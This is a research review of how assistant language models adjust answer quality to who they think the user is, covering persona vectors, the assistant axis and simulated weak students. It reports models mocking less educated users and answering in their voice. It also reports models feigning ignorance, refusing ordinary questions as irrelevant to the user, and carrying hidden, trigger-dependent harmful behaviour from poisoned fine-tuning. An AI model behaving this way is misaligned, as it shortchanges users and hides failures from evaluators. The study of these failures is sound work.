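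### Answers in the user's voice

Some of Claude's replies look more condescending than accommodating. When a less educated user asked about the amniotic egg, Claude answered in rural dialect that it had never heard of such a thing and that its own schooling had been practical. Asked about investing, it said that people in "my village" do not worry about complicated money matters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users.

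In these replies, Claude seems to have continued the text as if it were the person who wrote the prompt, including that person's ignorance, as a base model would. A teacher can simplify an explanation for a farmer without claiming to be one. The labeled turns of a chat are supposed to keep the assistant from writing as the user, but people often give an assistant a role by describing a character, and a biography followed by an exam question can look like such a request.

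Another reply, written in broken English and mentioning "our village", still described evaporation, condensation and rain correctly and noted that the water cycle never ends. The model can therefore imitate the user's manner with or without imitating their supposed lack of knowledge, and an accuracy score alone wouldn't measure the change in manner.

### Later models

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024. Akpinar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on somewhat newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They wrote the user descriptions in standard English, so dialect can't explain their results. They also instructed every model to be an objective assistant that answers accurately.

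One experiment varied the user's reading level and authority for three Claude models. Beginning readers included "a young student who likes learning about famous doctors", and the authority levels ranged from a high school student to a leading specialist. The table gives differences in accuracy, averaged over five sets of factual questions.

| Model | Advanced reader minus beginning reader | Specialist minus high school student |
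|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +3.3 points | −0.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.7 points | −1.1 points |

On average, specialists did not receive better answers than high school students, which suggests that these models don't give worse answers to everyone who seems to know less. Specialists did receive better answers on GPQA's difficult science questions in two of the three models. The reading-level gap is more consistent with a loss of accuracy. It was largest for Claude 3 Sonnet on biomedical questions (40.8% against 31.0%) and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA (53.8% against 48.5%). Akpinar and colleagues report that the Sonnet models often gave beginning readers wrong answers or redirected them to simpler material.

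A mismatch between the user and the question could lower accuracy far more. When the user's background was unrelated to the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 18.1% on the biomedical questions and from 87.6% to 60.0% on general trivia. A user description that suited the question raised its biomedical accuracy to 47.6%. Unrelated backgrounds lowered the biomedical accuracy of Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 by 3 to 4 points.

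Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. In 206, it refused, saying the question was irrelevant to the user. For example, it told a swimmer who asked who invented the hovercraft only that the question didn't relate to swimming. In 35 cases the model took on the user's identity, which suggests that the replies in Claude's village voice weren't unique to one experiment. In these failures, the model treats a fact about the user as a limit on what the conversation can cover, which has little to do with the user's skill.

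On one set of short factual questions, the instruction to be objective reduced the relative change in accuracy caused by unrelated descriptions from 22% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 89% to 58% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on harmless medical questions. Answers averaged 188 words when the user gave no identity, 259 for a patient, and 268 for a physician or a researcher. The difference between patients and physicians was not significant. On a separate set of safety questions, claiming to be an expert didn't reduce the share of answers that contained a warning. Sadi and colleagues had planned to score how complete the medical answers were but measured only their length. Their results suggest that these models adjusted length very little to expertise, but don't show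 whether patients got less accurate answers.

### Reading and changing a chatbot's picture of its user

Most users don't describe themselves, so an assistant that adjusts to them has to infer who they are. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open assistant model. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Probes trained on LLaMa2Chat's activations identified these traits in held-out conversations with 94% to 98% accuracy.

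The researchers also steered the model to test whether these traits affect its answers. For each trait, they asked 30 questions and generated two replies to each, steered in opposite directions, such as towards a college graduate and towards someone with little schooling. GPT-4 then had to match the replies to the two kinds of user. It succeeded on all 30 questions for education and age, and on 93% to 97% for gender and status, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

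These figures show that the replies fitted the user the model had been steered towards, but GPT-4 didn't check whether the replies were correct. Steering can also change the model's factual claims. When asked about travel to Hawaii, LLaMa2Chat first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low status, it said there were no direct flights. A useful adjustment would have recommended the cheaper connecting flights and still mentioned the direct ones.

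The question stayed the same, so damaged input can't explain the error about flights, and the assistant wasn't continuing a mistake in the prompt. Of the evidence here, this result comes closest to showing that a model's inference about its user can make an answer wrong. But it is a single example from an older model, and strong steering can push activations further than any real conversation would.

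Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the inferred traits beside the chat and let people change them. In a study with 19 participants, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. They were less accurate for women than for men (58.6% against 70.4%, averaged over all turns). All participants had a university degree, so the study couldn't test whether the probe recognizes real users with little schooling.

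Participants used the controls to compare answers. One got much shorter answers after changing the education or status setting. Another asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set the status to low and got an eight-day itinerary. Three got more detailed answers after setting the gender to male. These are anecdotes, but the users themselves considered some of the changes losses.

### A vector for expertise

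Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied expertise directly. They wrote one set of sentences in which a user claims knowledge, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which the user is new to the subject. They subtracted the average activations over the second set from the average over the first to get an expertise vector, as Karvonen did for chess skill. They scored each new prompt by how far the activations at its last token point in the vector's direction.

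The experiments used three small assistant models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations. The score was usually higher when the user's stated job matched the question. Adding the vector to the activations raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered the level. The models therefore seem to represent something like the user's expertise, and this representation affects how they write.

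As in Anthropic's comparison of countries, reading level doesn't measure correctness here. Fuentes and Mueller averaged two formulas, one of which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Ice floats in water" and "Ice sinks in water" both have four words and five syllables, so both get a grade of 0.72. The other formula counts unfamiliar words, so it would miss the error too.

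The hiring experiment measured decisions rather than style. Each model read résumés for an IT job and answered yes or no to hiring each candidate. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Model | Steered towards novice | Unmodified | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

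The candidate in this task is not the user, so the vector may represent the competence of whoever the text describes. It may also represent something broader than competence. Steering with vectors for adaptability and collaboration also changed hiring decisions, and Llama often gave higher expertise scores to the candidates it rejected than to those it accepted.

Fuentes and Mueller's main claim is that demographic details change a model's internal estimate of expertise even when the visible answer hardly changes. They added statements such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income" to the work questions. Race and gender barely changed the reading level of the answers but had more effect on the internal estimate, while income affected both.

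This claim needs some caution. Gemma-2-9B scored low-income, Black and Hispanic users higher, so the differences followed no common stereotype. The paper is inconsistent about these differences, because its text describes differences by race, but a figure caption reports no significant differences by race or gender, and an appendix reports none in the hiring task. The researchers also took the score right after the demographic word, where the activations still strongly reflect that word, so a shift there may not be a change in the model's estimate of the user's ability.

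Before the models were trained as assistants, the reading level of their answers differed much less between adults and children, and between users with more and less education. A base model should already be able to infer who wrote a prompt, but these models seem to have learned to adjust their answers to the reader largely after that stage.

### Systems that adapt to expertise on purpose

Some developers want assistants to estimate a user's expertise and adjust their answers to it. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) presents a system that does this separately for each question, because the same person may be an expert in chemistry and a beginner in business. The system considers the question's wording and the user's typing rhythm, since experts tend to type technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners. A language model places the user on a five-level scale, and the system then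 instructs the assistant how much detail and terminology to use.

Forty students asked 1,270 questions and rated their own expertise each time. The system's estimates were off by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 0.49 from the text alone and 1.16 for the best earlier method. The earlier methods are a weak comparison because the students called themselves novices for 651 of the questions, so always guessing "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95 levels. The new system's error was still less than half of that, and most of the improvement came from the text.

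Students rated ordinary answers 3.71 out of 5 and adapted answers 4.36. The adapted answers used the expertise that students had reported, not the system's estimate, so this is evidence that people like adaptation when the assistant has their level right. Satisfaction is also a risky measure of quality here, because a novice could well prefer the false claim that cold things are lighter to a correct sentence about density. Park and colleagues could check for this by having specialists grade the factual accuracy of both versions of each answer.

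## Does assistant training fix one competent writer across prompts?

Assistant training has moved models toward simulating one competent writer for every reply, but the writer they simulate still depends on the context. If training had fixed one competent writer, a careless question would get as accurate an answer as a careful one. The wording could still differ, because an assistant can adapt its wording to a novice while writing as an expert.

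### How training could weaken the effect of the prompt

Pretraining penalizes a model for predicting a good answer where the training text has a bad one, but assistant training rewards the good answer. Example dialogues pair ordinary questions, including clumsy ones, with careful replies. Human raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so the better reply wins even when the prompt is poor. Reinforcement learning on math or code rewards a correct result however the problem is worded.

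In the mixture formula, this amounts to a change in p(a), the weight of each author type before any evidence. Suppose training lowers the starting weight on careless programmers from 30% to 1% or 0.01%. An ideal predictor would then expect these bug rates for the next function:

| Starting weight on careless programmers | No functions yet | After one buggy function | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
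| 30% | 15.5% | 32.1% | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 34.3% | 40.0% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 38.7% |

A strong prior delays the effect of bad code but doesn't remove it. With a starting weight of 0.01%, three bugs barely matter, but six almost cancel the effect of the training.

Labels showing who wrote each turn of a chat could protect a model's answers from any amount of bad text by the user. If every kind of user gets the same competent assistant in the training dialogues, the user's mistakes are no evidence about the assistant, and they cancel out of the formula. The assistant's own mistakes don't cancel, so they should lower the quality of later answers more. However, in experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemini rarely continued harmful answers planted in its own turns unless the user asked it to.

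### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a similar account, which they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's reply to its prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

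They also describe a view, held by some developers, that assistant training mostly brings out abilities a base model already has. A base model has learned from both good and bad code and can write either, but good code isn't always the most probable continuation. If this view is right, training mainly makes the better writer more probable.

Some of their evidence comes from how training generalizes. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an AI assistant that answers in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although its training had included no examples of German replies. Assistants' answers also retain traces of human writers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when it explained why people crave sugar.

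Most internal features carry over from a base model to its assistant version. In one experiment by Minder and colleagues, under 1% of features were specific to the assistant version. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the carry-over look more complete than it is.

Mistakes are harder to interpret. If a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted an ignorant character or may not know the right temperature. Similarly, a model that gives a wrong answer after a poor prompt may be simulating a weak writer or may be unable to do better.

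Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains. At one extreme, the network only simulates characters, and the Assistant's traits explain everything an assistant does. At the other, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. An intermediate possibility is that training adds a mechanism that picks a character to suit the context.

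They illustrate this possibility with a model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. An assistant might similarly answer careful prompts as an expert and careless ones as a weaker writer. Tests that used only careful prompts would never reveal the weaker writer.

Marks and colleagues also tested what assistant models write outside the assistant's turn. In one test, a user offers one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and the model continues the user's sentence. When heads led to a dice problem and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 such prompts, it favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave both outcomes about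 equal probability, so assistant training had changed even the text the model writes in the user's voice.

However, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it behaved much like a base model. It treated the request as part of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. The Assistant persona therefore seems to depend largely on the chat format. If an assistant model received the half-finished letter to a landlord as plain text, it might still match the letter's quality, but Marks and colleagues didn't test this.

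Marks and colleagues expect the idea that training only brings out existing abilities to become less accurate as developers do more training after pretraining. They cite evidence on both sides, including a finding by Donoway and colleagues that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain a new ability. Training after pretraining grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't notice their account becoming less useful that year, though this was only an impression.

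Critics have suggested that reinforcement learning may reshape a character instead of selecting one. The model would still simulate something called the Assistant, but training would gradually change what honesty or helpfulness means for that character, until it resembled no writer in the pretraining text. In the formula, training would then change p(continuation | a, prompt) instead of p(a). Adjusting the probabilities of the invented programmers can't bring the bug rate of sampled code below 5%, but changing how the careful ones write code can. Such training could therefore make an assistant better than any writer it learned from, but it wouldn't guarantee the same quality after every prompt.

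Another criticism is that the account could explain almost any result. Models trained on insecure code became broadly harmful, supposedly because the code suggested a malicious writer. If the models had stayed harmless, a defender could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who know little about security. The criticism is weaker because the training examples contained flaws that an honest programmer would rarely add, but a prediction made before the experiment would have been better evidence.

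### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure character traits inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method, which starts from a description of a trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to suppress it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. For the trait "evil", *Steering at the Source* (2026) pairs an instruction to show malice with one to be ethical and helpful.

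According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original traits were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Steering with a trait's vector strengthened or weakened that trait, depending on the direction. The vectors also predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality. Hallucination is the closest of the three to poor quality, but a model can miscalculate or misread a question without making anything up.

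These traits originate before assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors keep changing throughout pretraining, mostly early on. Assistant training therefore begins with a model that can already represent good and bad characters.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model is from its usual character as a whole. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the axis as follows:

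1. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role.
2. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model really played it.
3. They averaged these role vectors and subtracted the result from the model's average activations when it answered as itself.

The main direction along which the roles differed closely matched the assistant axis. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were near the assistant end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. Competence seems to be part of the default character, but the axis doesn't measure skill. In Gemma and Llama, the roles least like the default assistant included the narcissist as well as the fool. In Qwen and Llama, the amateur and the teenager stood out on a different direction, which separated individuals from collectives such as a swarm.

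The axis also has a counterpart in base models. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. The default assistant therefore seems to be based on depictions of helpful professionals in the pretraining text.

Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along the axis by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. Requests for a specific voice in creative writing also caused drift, while technical questions, editing and how-to requests kept the models in place.

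A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest message. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the assistant end. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back, and when then asked for help getting a fake passport, it refused half the time.

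The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The particular role also mattered, since angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues could hold a model in place with a method they call activation capping, which changes the activations *h* in a layer by this rule:

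h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The rule moves activations that fall below τ back up to it and leaves the rest unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful role, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, math, emotional intelligence and instruction following.

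Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. But they measured drift in character, not competence. They didn't test whether a badly written question moves a model along the axis, or whether accuracy falls when it does. A coding question might keep the model near the assistant end even if it is full of typos.

### Retraining that leaves behavior dependent on context

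Further training can make a model look reliable without making it reliable. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when the question was how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were harmful, and when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

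They also mixed code with security flaws into ordinary helpful dialogues. With 20% flawed code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from under 2.1% to 31.2%. In another experiment, they trained models on flawed code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful dialogues. The models could pass the standard questions and still give harmful answers when the prompt resembled the flawed code from training.

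Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code presented as material for a security course gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. This qualifies the earlier finding that models trained this way stay harmless.

Retraining can therefore lower the formula's weight on a bad character in ordinary contexts but leave it high in contexts that resemble the bad examples. Such contexts may affect behavior through their surface form as much as through what they suggest about a character. In some experiments, Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to the training prompts that made the bad behavior acceptable. Similar instructions later triggered harmful answers even when they meant the opposite.

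The evidence for competence is weaker. The model trained on fish recipes was as accurate as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, but those questions contained no marine cues, so we can't tell whether the cues would have lowered its accuracy. Dubiński and colleagues also deliberately trained in the bad behavior, using small training sets. Ordinary assistant training isn't designed to associate careless prompts with bad answers, though it could do so by accident if its examples contained few careless prompts.

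### Asking an assistant to play a weak student

If a prompt could easily change which writer a model simulates, directly asking for a weak writer should lower the model's accuracy. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) proposes using simulated students to train novice teachers, who need practice with students who have mastered some skills but not others.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer 100 school math problems as a strong or a weak middle-school student, three times each. They described the weak student as anxious, low in confidence and careless with arithmetic, and told the models to make realistic mistakes. In another condition, the model reviewed its answer as the weak student and revised it to fit the role better. The table shows the share of correct answers.

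| Model | No role | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

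Playing the strong student made little difference, as we would expect if the models answered as strong students by default. The results for the weak student varied far more. In Senthil Kumar and colleagues' figures, only three of the seven models lost less than 5% of their accuracy, though they write that most did. The other four lost between 12 and 29 points, and Claude lost 72 after revising its answers.

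The reasoning model o1 hesitated and made mistakes in the role, but it then corrected them and gave the right answer, so its results did not change. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that o1's training taught it to go back over its mistakes.

They also added a worked example in which a weak student gets a problem wrong. Accuracy should fall after such an example whether the model infers the author or copies the example. It did fall in Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, but it rose from 74.0% to 93.3% in Claude and from 79.3% to 88.0% in GPT-4o.

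These tests measured obedience to an instruction and did not compare the models with real students. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) compared 11 models with American students on 489 questions from a national assessment. It used a standard statistical model of test results, in which a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question in place of the opponent. Each model's ability was then converted into a percentile among students in the same grade, so a perfect imitation of the average student would be at the 50th percentile.

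| Model | Grade 4 math, no role | Grade 4 math, average student | Grade 4 reading, no role | Grade 4 reading, average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

The two strongest models in the table hardly changed. GPT-3.5-turbo came fairly close to the average in both subjects, but in grade 8 math it fell to the 12th percentile. Qwen2.5-7B fell far below the average. Random choices would have put it at about the 4th percentile in reading, so the instruction seems to have disrupted its answers instead of making it answer like an average fourth-grader. Srivatsa and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that matched the average student in every grade and subject.

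Even when a simulated student gives wrong answers, it may not reason like a student. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave simulated students feedback that addressed the misconception behind their error, addressed a different one, or only said that the answer was wrong. The models corrected themselves about equally often in all three cases, apparently by dropping the role and working out the answer again. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models asked to reason as novices were more coherent, wordy and focused on the solution than real learners. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn that fluent conversation can hide such unrealistic patterns of error.

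A strong model's failure to play a novice suggests that training has given a competent writer a very high weight, since an explicit request is strong evidence that the user wants someone else. But the failure has other possible causes. The model may not know how novices go wrong, because most worked solutions in its training text come from people who could solve the problem. *Embracing Imperfection* (2025) found that simulations of weaker students gave overly advanced answers, and used records of students' past work to make them more realistic. A model may also simulate the novice well at first and then correct the mistakes out of habit, as o1 did.

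A request for poor work is also different from a poor prompt. A user who asks a model to play a weak student usually writes well, so the prompt contains little poor writing for the model to match. A model could therefore fail to play a novice and still do worse when the prompt contains someone else's errors. Even reasoning models lost accuracy when Cheng and colleagues gave them a wrong solution.

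Success at playing a novice is also hard to interpret, because the model may still know what a novice doesn't. Maia-2 predicted beginners' blunders while representing the threats they missed, and Jiao and colleagues point out that novice-like errors don't show that a simulation has a novice's knowledge. Claude's 27% therefore shows that it can produce weak answers on request, but not that it had become less able to solve the problems.

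### Base models against their assistant versions

The most direct test would be to give a base model and its assistant version the same careful and careless prompts and compare how much accuracy each loses on the careless ones. No one appears to have published such a test, but a few experiments compare models before and after assistant training in related ways.

Assistant training seems to make models copy fewer small errors. Further training on human judgments made two series of models more likely to correct the misspelled sentence in McKenzie and colleagues' contest. Assistants also rarely reproduce the spelling mistakes in users' requests.

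Assistant training has less effect on errors that look like a consistent rule. Halawi and colleagues found that swapped labels still misled the instruction-trained models they examined. Training can also add new ways for the prompt to affect the answer. For example, Fuentes and Mueller found that models adjusted the reading level of their answers mostly after assistant training.

The largest improvement came from training on conversations with planted wrong answers. Nam and colleagues found that this helped a small model far more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Rewarding correct answers therefore protects a model better if the training includes bad contexts.

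This evidence suggests that assistant training partly reduces models' tendency to match the quality of their output to the prompt. Mostly, it makes them copy fewer surface errors, and wrong answers and false rules in the context can still mislead them. We don't know how much it reduces this tendency when the prompt is ordinary careless writing, because the studies of such writing tested only assistants.

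A comparison would need to separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method by Askell and colleagues that turned a base model into a rough assistant by placing fourteen helpful conversations before the user's question. Researchers could test a base model with and without those conversations, alongside its trained version. If the conversations alone kept accuracy steady after carelessly written prompts, evidence of a competent writer would be enough to prevent a drop. If only the trained version stayed accurate, its steadiness would have to come from changes to the model's parameters.
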